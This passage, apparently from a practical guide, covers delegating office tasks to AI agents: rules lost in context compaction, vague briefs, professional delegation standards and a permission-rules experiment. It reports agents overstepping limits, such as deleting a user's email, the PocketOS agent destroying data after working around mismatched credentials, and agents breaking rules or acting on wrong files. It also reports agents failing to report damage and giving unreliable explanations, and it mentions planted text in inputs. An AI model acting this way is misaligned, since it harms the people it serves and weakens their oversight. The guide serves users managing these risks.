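Compaction loses some kinds of instructions more often than others. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) collected 269 requirements and limits that users had stated in 44 real coding sessions, and checked whether each appeared in the next summary. About 19% did not. The summaries left out only 6% of requirements about what to build, but about 36% of instructions about how to work and about 36% of those about what to leave alone.

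They suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and an agent can continue without knowing what it was supposed to leave alone. It can recover much of the other information by rereading its files, but a prohibition typed into the chat usually exists nowhere else.

The losses build up because each summary draws on the one before. In another test, the agents started with three rules against cheating. On average, about one was missing from the first summary, two from the tenth, and nearly all three by the thirtieth, even though the agents had explicit instructions to include constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7. Earlier and more frequent compaction barely affected the quality of the work for the two models with the longest contexts that compacted often enough to judge. A user who checked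 only the quality of the work would see no sign that a rule was missing.

Wang and colleagues found that far fewer instructions survived, only 17% on average. But they tested mostly small open models and inserted the instructions into very long histories, many of them stitched together from separate conversations, so the manager will probably get better results. Their comparisons may be more useful to her than the average. Instructions survived more often when users labelled them as important, repeated them or stated them late in the session. Shorter histories helped most, and about 90% of instructions survived in one set of tests at 10,000 tokens.

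Rules specific to one office are especially likely to be lost when an agent's history is compacted into a summary. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, let them work, and then asked for something the rule forbade. No model broke the rule while the full history was in its context, but after compaction the models broke it in 30% of runs. The rate rose by 50 percentage points for company rules, such as a spending limit, compared with six for rules against things models tend to refuse anyway, such as handing over a secret key. The manager's rule against writing to tenants who dispute a bill is a company rule. Chen deliberately used very short summaries, which made losses more likely.

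The rule's location also matters. In a smaller test with three of the models, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, the block of instructions that the harness keeps in place throughout a session. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was in the user's chat and by 45 when it was in memory. After deleting Yue's email, OpenClaw told her that it had saved her approval rule to memory and wouldn't repeat the mistake. Chen's result suggests that she shouldn't rely on a rule saved there.

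OpenClaw has since changed how it compacts. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, it now keeps a copy of the user's current request through repeated compactions and shows how many have taken place, but older details can still drop out of the context.

### What the manager can check, and what she can't fix

She can start by listing each source the agent will read and who can write to it. Anyone can write to the mailbox. If she copies the relevant messages from the 30 tenants into a separate folder and connects only that folder, she removes most text from strangers and most outdated material. The tenants' emails remain untrusted, which is acceptable while the agent can only write drafts.

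Next, she should check the add-ons. Most products list the installed skills and connected tools, and she can remove any the task doesn't need. A skill's instructions are usually in plain language, so she can read them. If a skill includes a script that nobody in the office understands, she should do without that skill unless she has good reason to trust whoever wrote it.

She should also open the saved memory and any rule files and delete whatever is outdated or unfamiliar. Yue searched her rule files by hand and still wasn't sure she had found everything, so turning memory off is more dependable if the product allows it.

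Starting a new session clears what the agent read earlier and postpones compaction. Ten 200-word emails for each of thirty tenants come to 60,000 words, or roughly 80,000 tokens. A model with a million-token context can hold that easily. With a 128,000-token context, OpenClaw compacts by default at about 96,000 tokens, and the harness's own instructions and the drafts could fill the remaining 16,000 or so. In that case, the manager could handle ten tenants per session and restate her rules at the start of each one.

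Some products offer a stricter mode, such as Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI has been rolling out to personal and small business ChatGPT accounts since June 2026. It limits the outgoing requests that could carry data to an attacker. Planted text can still enter the context and distort an answer, so the mode would protect tenants' correspondence from theft but wouldn't catch a false account number.

Only the developer can make the model better at resisting planted text or change how compaction works. Wang and colleagues had a small model pick out the user's restrictions, store them separately and add them back after each compaction, and over 90% survived. Chen's version, which reinserts the rules word for word, eliminated violations in the main tests using about 47 tokens. Fixes this small ought to be standard. The manager can't add them herself, and she may find no mention of them in her product's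 settings. She can ask the supplier whether the product keeps her instructions word for word after compaction, and treat a vague answer as a no.

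## Is the task stated well enough to hand over?

An agent can follow incomplete instructions exactly and still do the wrong thing. The manager's one-sentence request left several choices open, including whether "write to the late payers" meant drafting letters or sending them. She is unlikely to notice these gaps because she already knows what she meant.

### What requests leave out

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies how agents handle requests with missing information and sorts the gaps into four kinds. A request may leave unclear what to produce ("Write the summary"), which limits apply ("Book a reasonable flight"), which source to use ("Use the latest dataset") or what a phrase means in that workplace ("Send the report to the team"). The manager's sentence has gaps of all four kinds.

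*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, describes three ways an agent can respond to a gap in a request. It can ask about the gap, state an assumption and carry on, or carry on as if the request were complete. In the last case, the user sees the agent's guess only in the result. For example, if an agent writes a letter demanding a full month's rent from a tenant who has already paid half, the property manager will catch the mistake only if she knows about the payment.

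In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of different gaps in a task's instructions. They took 48 tasks with complete instructions and wrote six worse versions of each, in which the goal, the background information or the limits were vague or missing. They ran every version, including the complete one, three times on each of 20 combinations of model and harness, for 20,160 runs in all.

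| Missing from the instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Sources and other background | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

A missing goal usually does little harm, because the work doesn't get done and the user notices. Missing limits are worse. When limits were missing, the agents finished as often as they did with complete instructions, but every finished run broke a limit, and a user who checked only the finished work would have seen nothing wrong.

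The 4.7% doesn't show how often agents overstep in ordinary work, because no agent can reliably obey a rule it hasn't seen, and Huang and colleagues deliberately supplied tools that would break the rules. But when the instructions stated the limits vaguely, 46.6% of runs kept to them, so even a vague prohibition is worth writing down.

Models that succeeded with complete instructions didn't necessarily succeed with incomplete ones. Of the five models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates when the instructions were complete and the lowest average rates when they were incomplete.

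Vagueness about which object to act on seems especially dangerous. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave coding agents 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting an old branch of a project, and worded each task in 32 ways. When the request named the exact object and the agent acted, it did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time. With the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one" when several objects fit the description, that rate fell to 8.6%, and the agent acted on a wrong object 75.1% of the time. Vagueness about the action was less harmful. The manager should therefore give the agent a file's name rather than ask it to use "the latest list".

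### Do agents ask?

Agents mostly don't ask questions when a task is incomplete. In Ji and colleagues' tests, they asked a question in between 1.7% and 44.5% of runs, depending on the model and the harness. Across all the incomplete versions in Huang and colleagues' tests, the average was between 8.5% and 10.7% for three harnesses and 26.6% for the fourth.

Ji and colleagues' agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread to a shared or live system and nobody could undo it (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). They asked more often when it was unclear which object the task referred to. The researchers suggest that an unclear object gives the agent an obvious question to ask, such as which of three files to use, while a dangerous action signals risk but doesn't point to a missing fact.

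The same reasoning probably explains why agents rarely ask about missing limits, since nothing in the instructions shows that a prohibition has been left out. Huang and colleagues estimated how often agents would succeed if every agent that asked a question then performed as well as it did with complete instructions. Success would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the limits were missing.

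Agents do much better when they ask for missing information and get answers. Pu and colleagues chose 100 tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete in at least one of three attempts. With some of the information removed, it completed 47%, and when it could also question a simulated user, it completed 78%. GPT-5.2 went from 42% to 74%, and asked questions in 97% of its trials. Ordinary vagueness should lower completion rates less than this, because the researchers picked half of the incomplete requests for the fact that agents always failed without the missing information. The simulated user also knew every missing answer and was always available, which may not be true of a real user.

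How often a model asks also depends on the kind of work. On coding tasks, GPT-5.2 still asked in 81% of trials, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and Gemini 3 Flash never did. All of these models have successors, which may behave differently.

A user can influence how often the agent asks questions. Pu and colleagues added a note about the user's availability to Sonnet 4.5's instructions. The model asked 266 questions in 300 trials when told that the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when told that the user was very busy. The answers improved its score by 25.6 points in the first case and 16.7 in the second. Telling an agent not to bother you with details can therefore lead to worse results, though more questions aren't always better. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask useful questions about coding tasks, which matched GPT-5's results while asking an average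 of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). To avoid this, it says the model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate".

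The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. They should also consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have answers so obvious that they don't show what a model should do in a hard case.

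Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution*, which it uses in training. In it, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, but accept that rules make more sense where errors would be severe. They want Claude not to undermine people who tell it to stop an action. They also warn that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

This kind of guidance leaves the model to decide when a question is worth asking, and it will sometimes decide badly. The harness also affects how often the model asks, and the developer's document can't remove that effect. In Ji and colleagues' tests, the same OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex and 10.5% in OpenCode. A user who wants the agent to stop at a particular point should say so in the brief, and block the action if it matters enough.

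### What a usable brief contains

A usable brief states the outcome wanted, what the agent must not touch, the limits on time and money, when to stop and ask, and what evidence will show that the work is done. In nursing, whoever delegates a task must similarly give clear directions. Huang and colleagues advise users to state the limits first, then the result they want, then the sources.

Nobody can specify everything, so the user needs a way to choose. Pu and colleagues had a model score each piece of information in a task for criticality, meaning whether the task would fail without it, and guessability, meaning whether the agent could work it out. Each score was 0, 0.5 or 1, and they ranked the pieces by

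priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

The ranking was originally used to decide what to remove, but it works just as well for deciding what to include. The manager might give her rule about disputed bills a criticality of 1 and a guessability of 0, for a priority of 1. She might give the greeting at the top of the letter a criticality of 0.5 and a guessability of 1, for a priority of 0, so she can leave it out.

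Her poor brief was one sentence: "Find the unpaid invoices and write to the late payers." A better one has nine lines, each of which spares the agent at least one guess.

| Line in the better brief | Guess it prevents |
|---|---|
| Draft one reminder for each of the 30 tenants in the file "Overdue 7 December". | Which invoices are overdue, and which list is current |
| If a tenant has paid part of the bill, ask only for the rest. | Whether a part-payment counts as unpaid |
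| Use the email address in the file, even if a message gives another. | Which of two addresses is right |
| Follow the template. Don't mention fees, eviction or court. | How stern to be |
| Save the letters as drafts. Don't send anything or change the file. | Whether "write to" means "send", and whether to correct the records |
| If a tenant's emails mention a dispute or a payment plan, don't draft a letter. List the tenant separately and cite the email. | Whether someone with a grievance should get a reminder |
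| If an email and the file disagree about an amount, stop and ask me. I'm at my desk until noon. | Which figure to believe |
| Stop after an hour, finished or not. Don't buy or sign up for anything. | How long to keep trying, and whether to pay for a tool that would help |
| Finish with a table of each tenant's amount, due date and last payment, and list any assumptions you made. | What counts as finished |

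The manager leaves out the total that the letters should add up to, because it is a better check if the agent doesn't know it in advance.

The better brief still has gaps. For example, two tenants may share a flat and a debt, and the brief doesn't specify whether both should get a letter. The agent's list of assumptions may show what it guessed, but only if it recognised that it was guessing. The brief takes perhaps ten minutes to write, and next month she can reuse it with a new file name and any lines needed to avoid repeating this month's mistakes.

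### When is an instruction enough?

An instruction such as "Don't send anything" works only if it stays in the model's context, which it may not in a long session, and the model follows it. Removing the tool for sending email prevents the agent from using that tool, but the agent could still send email another way, such as through a browser that is signed in to the mailbox.

Models follow clear instructions most of the time. In Huang and colleagues' study, 98.7% of runs with complete instructions stayed within the limits. If that rate held for office work and each task were independent, someone who handed over 50 tasks a year would have about a 48% chance of at least one breach (1 − 0.987^50). That risk is acceptable for a rule about tone, but far too high for a rule against sending threatening letters.

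An instruction is enough when the user will notice if the agent breaks it and can easily fix the result. This covers a letter's layout, the order of the work and, while the letter is still a draft, its tone. Sending, deleting and paying need an enforced limit. For spending, the user can keep card details out of the agent's reach or, if the task requires a purchase, supply a card with a low limit.

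Ji and colleagues blame the PocketOS deletion on a request that didn't confine the agent to the test system. That explanation seems too simple, because the agent already had written warnings against destructive actions in its context. A better-worded request might also have failed, but the agent couldn't have used a token it couldn't read.

Some rules are too subtle for any permission setting to enforce. A setting can block every letter, but it can't block letters based on whether the bill is disputed. For a rule like that, the manager can write the instruction and review each draft herself.

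An enforced limit is also worth mentioning in the brief, because an agent that runs into an unexplained block may look for a way around it, as the PocketOS agent did when its credentials didn't match.

### Does it help to read the plan first?

Many agents will write a plan and wait for approval before they act. This gives the user a chance to catch a wrong guess early, if she can recognise it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, and some could correct each step as the agent carried it out. Three of the six plans were flawed.

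Most people trusted the flawed plans. Among those who couldn't edit them, between 79% and 97% said the plan would give a correct outcome, depending on the task and the group. Being able to edit the plans didn't make people better judges of them. The edits made each of the three good plans slightly worse on average.

Trusting a flawed plan was sometimes less serious than it sounds. The plan for the credit card bill didn't match the researchers' reference, but the agent still completed the task correctly 78% of the time without help, so people who trusted the plan were usually right about the result. The currency task is much stronger evidence of misplaced trust. Its plan put two trades into one step, and the agent carried out only one. Of the people who couldn't edit this plan, 80% to 89% trusted it, and it failed every time. When people could edit it, it succeeded 10% to 13% of the time.

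A good plan didn't guarantee a good result either. The plan for a trip to Japan was correct, but the agent then tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. It succeeded in 6% of cases when people couldn't intervene, and in 23% when they could correct individual steps but not the plan.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a very old model by now, and the participants were paid volunteers with no real money at stake. Current models write much better plans, but that doesn't make people better at spotting the remaining errors, which may be harder to see in an otherwise good plan.

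The manager will probably catch more if she compares the plan with her brief line by line than if she just asks whether it looks sensible. Each action she requested should have its own step, and she should question any step she didn't request. The plan should also name the file the agent will use. Writing a plan may also lead the agent to ask questions. Pu and colleagues compared four ways of prompting GPT-5.2 and found that the agent asked the most questions when it had to plan first, although it completed more tasks with a simpler method.

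### Which decisions do people want to keep?

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* reports a survey of 289 US adults, who each rated one scenario from each of nine areas of life, out of 45 scenarios in total. They wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15.0% of ratings and none of it in 16.0%. They were most willing to hand over the entire task in communication (25.3%) and travel (21.1%), and much less willing in work (11.1%), physical health (10.4%) and mental health (10.0%). For mental health, 31.8% wanted no AI involvement.

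Some respondents named the step they wanted to keep for themselves. One would let an AI find and coordinate appointment times but wanted it to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Another wanted to review major changes to a health routine.

However, few people said this unprompted. The survey asked everyone who would accept some AI help how they wanted the AI to do the task. Only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for a person, and only 3.3% asked for sources, reasoning or proof that the AI had done the work. These were short answers about imaginary tasks, so people may have taken some of these conditions for granted. But in the study by Pochampally and colleagues, all 20 students remarked on an agent sending an email without asking. People seem to care a good deal about approving such actions but still leave that condition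 out when they describe the job. If the manager is like them, the lines she is most likely to leave out of her first draft are the instruction to save drafts only and the request for evidence.

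## What do established professions require before work is delegated?

Professional bodies for nurses, lawyers and auditors have written rules about what someone must establish before relying on another person's work. These rules are weak evidence that any particular precaution prevents harm, because they exist partly to settle who takes the blame and most of them predate AI agents. They are better evidence of what experienced delegators have learned to worry about.

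### Nursing

The main American document is the *National Guidelines for Nursing Delegation* (2019), a joint statement by the American Nurses Association and the National Council of State Boards of Nursing. It defines delegation as letting someone perform a specific activity outside their usual role, so asking a care assistant to do a routine part of her job is only an assignment. Delegation must meet five conditions, which nurses call the five rights.

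| Right | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Task | The activity is in the assistant's job description or the workplace's written policies, which also set its limits. |
| Circumstance | The patient is stable. If that changes, the assistant tells the nurse, who reconsiders the delegation. |
| Person | The nurse, the employer and the assistant all make sure that the assistant has the skills for this activity. |
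| Directions and communication | The nurse gives instructions specific to the patient, including what to record and when to report. The assistant asks about anything unclear, agrees to the task, and changes nothing without consulting the nurse. |
| Supervision and evaluation | The nurse monitors the work, stays ready to step in, and follows up with the assistant and the patient afterwards. |

A nurse may never delegate clinical reasoning, nursing judgement or critical decisions. An assistant might measure a patient's blood pressure, for example, but the nurse decides what a low reading means.

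The employer has to confirm that the assistant can do the particular activity, since general ability isn't enough. The employer must also keep the test results on file and test again periodically, because people get worse at procedures they rarely perform. The assistant must turn the task down if she doesn't feel competent to do it, and she can't pass it on to anyone else.

Most of this happens before any nurse delegates anything. The employer names a nurse leader, who decides which activities nurses may delegate, to whom and in what circumstances. The nurse caring for the patient then decides whether to delegate in each case. The owner of the lettings office skipped the earlier stage by setting up the agent's connections without deciding what it should do with them.

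When a nurse delegates an activity to an assistant, the nurse stays accountable for the patient, and the assistant is fully responsible for carrying out the activity. ANA and NCSBN exclude hospital handoffs, in which one licensed nurse transfers responsibility for a patient to another, from delegation. Handing a task to an AI agent is much closer to delegation than to a hospital handoff, since the office stays responsible for the tenants.

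### Law

US lawyers work under state rules, most of which are based on the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA). Rule 5.1 requires lawyers who manage a firm or supervise other lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the lawyers under them meet their professional duties. Rule 5.3 requires the same efforts when they oversee people who aren't lawyers, such as paralegals. A supervising lawyer is also responsible for a paralegal's misconduct if she ordered or approved it, or if she learned of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing.

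In 2012 the American Bar Association changed "Assistants" to "Assistance" in the title of Rule 5.3 and expanded its comments on the rule to cover services that depend on technology. Meyers and Adler (2026) describe this change in *Who supervises the system?* but think the rules still don't directly address software that acts by itself. Meyers is chief executive of the law firm Akerman, and Adler is its head of AI governance.

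The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies the existing rules to generative AI. A lawyer needs a reasonable understanding of what a tool does, what its limits are and how its output may fail, but doesn't have to become an engineer. The amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task. Submitting AI-generated work without verifying it can breach the duties of competence and of honesty towards the court.

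That opinion mostly concerns text that a lawyer reads before using. State bars have since addressed agents, and they disagree about what a lawyer is supervising. Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) treats AI as a "non-lawyer assistant", much like a paralegal. Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026) also relies on Rule 5.3, but there the lawyer supervises the company that provides the agent, as NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) points out. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) bases the duty to supervise "technological agents" on the lawyer's own competence. North Carolina State Bar's *2024 Formal Ethics Opinion 1* (2024) places AI somewhere between ordinary office software and support staff.

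A lawyer who thinks of the agent as a paralegal will read its drafts, while one who thinks of it as a supplier's service will check the supplier's credentials, security and contract. Oregon extends that check to the other companies whose software the supplier uses. A careful user needs to check both the drafts and the supplier, because reading a letter doesn't reveal where the tenant's data went, and an agent from a supplier with excellent security can still write a bad letter.

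Oregon gives the example of a lawyer who tells an agent to turn an enquirer into a client, and the agent sends an engagement letter without consulting the lawyer. In Oregon, a person may become a client simply by reasonably believing she has hired the lawyer, so even a perfectly written letter could commit the lawyer to an unwanted case. Oregon considers it prudent to require a lawyer's approval for an agent's autonomous actions.

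The Alabama State Bar advises lawyers to define in writing what an agent may do on its own, require a documented human check before any action on a client's matter, and audit the activity logs regularly. California's guidance calls for more oversight of agents with more autonomy, and forbids lawyers to let an agent file documents or communicate with a court on its own. This is guidance on existing duties. According to the Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, the state's bar committee left the term "agentic AI" out of its draft amendments to the rules themselves, although the California Supreme Court had specifically asked it to address such tools.

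The newest documents address agents separately. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, have one guideline for supervising staff, vendors and automated systems and another for agents and "systems authorized to act". Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, reports that the Florida Bar is considering an opinion that agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgement. A committee is due to vote on it in the second week of December, and final approval would probably not come before spring.

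Courts punish lawyers who fail to check their filings. In July 2025, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from a case because their filings contained citations that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had added the citations without verifying them, though anyone with access to a legal database could have found the problem in minutes. The other two hadn't used ChatGPT, but their names were on the filings.

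### Auditing

Auditors often rely on experts in fields they don't know. An auditor of a property company may need a valuer to estimate what its buildings are worth. International Standard on Auditing 620 requires the auditor to evaluate the valuer's competence, capabilities and objectivity. Competence means expertise in this kind of valuation, and capability means being able to apply that expertise to this job, with enough time and resources. Objectivity would be in doubt if the valuer owned shares in the company.

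The auditor also has to understand enough about valuation to define the work and judge the result, and agrees with the valuation expert on the scope and on who does what. Afterwards, the auditor considers whether the findings are reasonable and fit the other evidence, whether the assumptions and methods make sense, and whether any important source data are complete and accurate. How much of this is needed depends on the risk and on the auditor's experience with the expert's earlier work. The auditor remains solely responsible for the audit opinion.

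This is probably the most useful professional model for someone using an AI agent. A nurse can usually do the task she delegates and would recognise a mistake, but an auditor often can't redo the valuation, so she tests what went into it and compares the result with things she knows independently. The manager does something similar when she compares the agent's list of late payers with the total in the accounts software.

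### Agency law

In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American common law by the American Law Institute, is influential but doesn't bind courts. Under section 7.05, a principal is liable for harm that an agent causes to others if the harm results from the principal's own negligence in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling the agent. For example, a firm would be liable if it hired a delivery driver without asking whether he could drive, and he injured someone because he couldn't.

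An AI agent isn't an agent in this sense, because the Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when they malfunction in ways nobody anticipated. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in 2024, when it ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had relied on wrong advice from the airline's website chatbot. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

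Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, a program can form a contract for its user even if no person reviewed the terms. An agent that renews a subscription may therefore have made a binding purchase.

So section 7.05 doesn't directly cover a task given to software, although ordinary negligence law may lead to a similar result. The difference between software and an employee could matter to a tenant who receives a wrongful threat. If an employee carelessly sent it, the employer would normally be liable, however well she had chosen and supervised him. If software sent it, a court has no employee's negligence to attribute to her, so the tenant may have to show that the office or the software's maker was careless. The care the office took beforehand would therefore matter more than it would with an employee.

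### What the rules have in common

All of these rules concern competence for the task at hand, which a good general reputation doesn't establish. Under them, the person delegating should explain the work and supervise it more closely when more could go wrong. The professional remains responsible for delegated work in every case, though in nursing the assistant shares that responsibility.

The professional rules also reserve some decisions for the professional. Nurses keep clinical judgement, auditors keep the audit opinion, and the Alabama State Bar tells lawyers never to delegate legal judgement, negotiation or strategy to AI. A literal ban on delegating judgement would rule out most uses of agents, because an agent makes small judgements whenever a request leaves something open, such as which emails are relevant to a debt. California's wording is easier to apply, since it bars agents from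 making substantive legal determinations "without meaningful lawyer supervision and review". Outside the professions, naming the reserved decisions seems more practical. The manager would decide whether a tenant with a grievance gets a letter, and whether any letter mentions eviction.

### Where the comparison with human delegates fails

A licence shows a stranger that the holder has been tested and could lose her livelihood by misbehaving. Meyers and Adler write that an agentic system has "no license to lose or judgment to train".

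A user can fairly easily replace the missing test by running trials on the kind of work she plans to delegate, much as nursing requires proof of competence for each activity. The timing of later tests has to change, because a supplier can replace an agent's model overnight, whereas a human assistant's skills fade gradually. The State Bar of California expects lawyers to reassess a system periodically because of such updates, and also when they use it for a new kind of task.

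It is harder to assess how much the lack of a penalty for the agent matters. Its importance is easy to exaggerate, because most care assistants avoid hurting patients for reasons that have little to do with discipline, and developers train models to avoid harm too. But discipline also removes people who keep making dangerous mistakes. If the manager finds that her agent is careless, she can stop using it, but she can't stop other offices from using the same model. She also can't rely on the threat of punishment to make it careful next time, so she has to limit what it can access and do.

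The Alabama State Bar advises lawyers to treat an AI draft like a first draft from a first-year associate, and to review its substance as well as proofread it. This is good advice about how much to review, but the comparison may mislead lawyers about where to look. An associate who writes a clear, well-organised brief has usually read the cases in it, but a model's abilities are less even, and it can write an equally clear brief that cites invented cases. A supervisor who reads closely only where the writing is weak could miss these serious errors.

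A nurse can step in while an assistant works, but an AI agent can act too quickly for that. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. Alabama's human check before any action would solve this, but applying it to every search would remove most of the benefit of using an agent. Watching several agents at once is even less realistic. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the management term "span of control", the number of workers one manager can oversee effectively, and note that the equivalent limit for AI agents has not been worked out.

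Professional delegation also depends on the delegate speaking up. The nursing assistant has to ask questions, refuse work she can't do and report anything unusual. Agents often fill gaps in their instructions without asking and fail to mention damage they have done. An article in the National Law Review describes "reasoning logs" as a paper trail of every autonomous action and a way for lawyers to explain how they reached a strategy. A record of tool calls is valuable, but an agent's written reasons are less reliable, as the PocketOS agent's confession showed.

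Nursing's ban on passing delegated work to someone else is also difficult to apply to AI agents. Some agents start further agents to handle parts of a task, and the Oregon State Bar emphasises that they can do so without human input. The user may not know how many agents were started or which of her instructions each one received.

### Don't tools and contractors raise the same problems?

The Alabama State Bar argues that AI creates no new duties for lawyers and only applies existing ones in a new setting. People already manage similar risks with spreadsheets and building contractors without treating them as new ethical problems. A spreadsheet has no licence, can't be penalised, and can miscalculate a thousand invoices before anyone notices. A contractor may be excellent at roofs but poor at drains, work while the owner is away, and claim to have finished a job he hasn't started.

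This reply is mostly right. The professional rules have always covered more than employees whom a supervisor could watch. Auditors rely on outside experts, and Rule 5.3 covers outside services. It would be strange to excuse a lawyer for filing invented cases because software made them up, or to judge her more strictly than if a paralegal had.

An AI agent weakens the usual protections against both bad tools and bad contractors. People trust a spreadsheet because it repeats the same calculation in the same way, so a test on last month's figures is good evidence of how it will handle this month's. An agent may handle two similar emails differently. People trust a contractor with decisions partly because he can be sued, carries insurance and wants to be hired again. An agent makes many of the same decisions but has no assets or insurance of its own. The user may have a claim against the supplier,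 but only if the contract and the law allow it, so she should read the contract's limits on liability before giving the agent a task where a mistake would be expensive.

### Which requirements carry over?

| What professions require | What a user can do with an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Written limits on the task | The same |
| Clear directions for this case | The same |
| Reserved decisions | The same, with each decision named in the brief |
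| Responsibility stays with the delegator | The same, except that the agent can't take a share |
| A licence or other proof of competence | Run trials on this kind of task, and repeat them after an update |
| A delegate who asks questions and refuses unsuitable work | Look for gaps in the brief, and state when the agent must stop and ask |
| Honest reports from the delegate | Check results against records the agent didn't write |
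| A supervisor who can step in | Require approval before actions that outsiders will see or that nobody can undo |
| No passing the work on | Switch off helper agents, or confirm that the same limits bind them |
| Discipline for misconduct | Limit the agent's access, and check what the supplier is liable for |

The requirements in the first four rows also apply when delegating to an AI agent, because they govern the person who delegates. Those in the other rows depend on something a human delegate has, such as a qualification, a reason to be careful or a willingness to admit a mistake. For an AI agent, each of them needs a substitute that doesn't.

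Some substitutes for these safeguards are much better than others. Requiring approval before an agent sends a letter may be safer than watching an employee, who could post it while the manager is at lunch. Relying on the manager to notice unsuitable work is a weaker substitute for a delegate who would refuse it. A new employee might look at a list of thirty tenants and mention that one died last month, but an agent will probably draft that tenant's letter unless it reads about the death.

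In a small office, the written limits could fit on one page. The owner might state that agents may read tenants' messages and draft replies, that only a named member of staff may send letters or change the ledger, and that nobody may connect a new account without asking him. The Alabama State Bar warns about lawyers who leave AI entirely to staff without the training to spot its errors. The same problem would arise if the manager gave the reminders to a temporary worker who could operate the agent but didn't know which tenants were in dispute with the office. The page should therefore also name someone who knows the tenants to review the letters.

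## Do people make these checks, and do the checks help?

The owner's page of limits would help only if the owner used it to decide some questions before an agent started work. In August 2026, Yan gave people without software backgrounds the chance to decide such questions in advance, and most of them postponed the decision.

### An experiment with standing rules

Yan recruited US residents online, excluded anyone who worked in software, and analysed results from 113 people. Each spent about 11 minutes on the study and supervised a scripted assistant through the same simulated day, in which it sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for what the user had asked and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

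One group of 34 people allowed or refused every action. For a second group of 44, a model reviewed the actions beforehand, allowed eight and left ten for the person to decide, including all seven overreach actions. The other 35 people first set a standing rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and opening private information. Five routine actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar, were not covered by these rules and went ahead automatically.

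| | Approved each action | Automated review | Set rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the share of overreach blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower among the people who set rules than among those who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), so about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person went ahead. The share was also 14.5 points lower than in the group with automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most of the necessary actions went ahead in all three groups.

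The rules did little because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask", and 16 people set all four of theirs to "ask". The "ask" rules sent 199 overreach actions back to users during the day, and users approved 133 of them. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so users had approved most of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

This explains why the rules didn't help, but not why people who set them did worse than people who had none. Both groups saw the same descriptions of the same seven actions, yet the rule-setters approved 66.8% of the overreach requests they saw, and the people with no rules approved 40.3%. Selection could explain some of the gap, since anyone who chose "never" for private information didn't see those requests. It can't explain all of it, because Yan counts the actions that "never" rules stopped as blocked, and the rule-setters still let through 60% of all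 overreach. They don't seem to have hurried, as they spent about nine seconds on each request. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the danger, but the study didn't ask for their reasons.

"Never" rules stopped only overreach when the day's tasks didn't require the forbidden kind of action. Ten people forbade access to private information, and their rules stopped 20 overreach actions and no useful ones. The other six "never" rules stopped 11 overreach actions, but also 11 actions that the tasks required. For example, a person who forbade all spending couldn't get the airport ride she had asked for.

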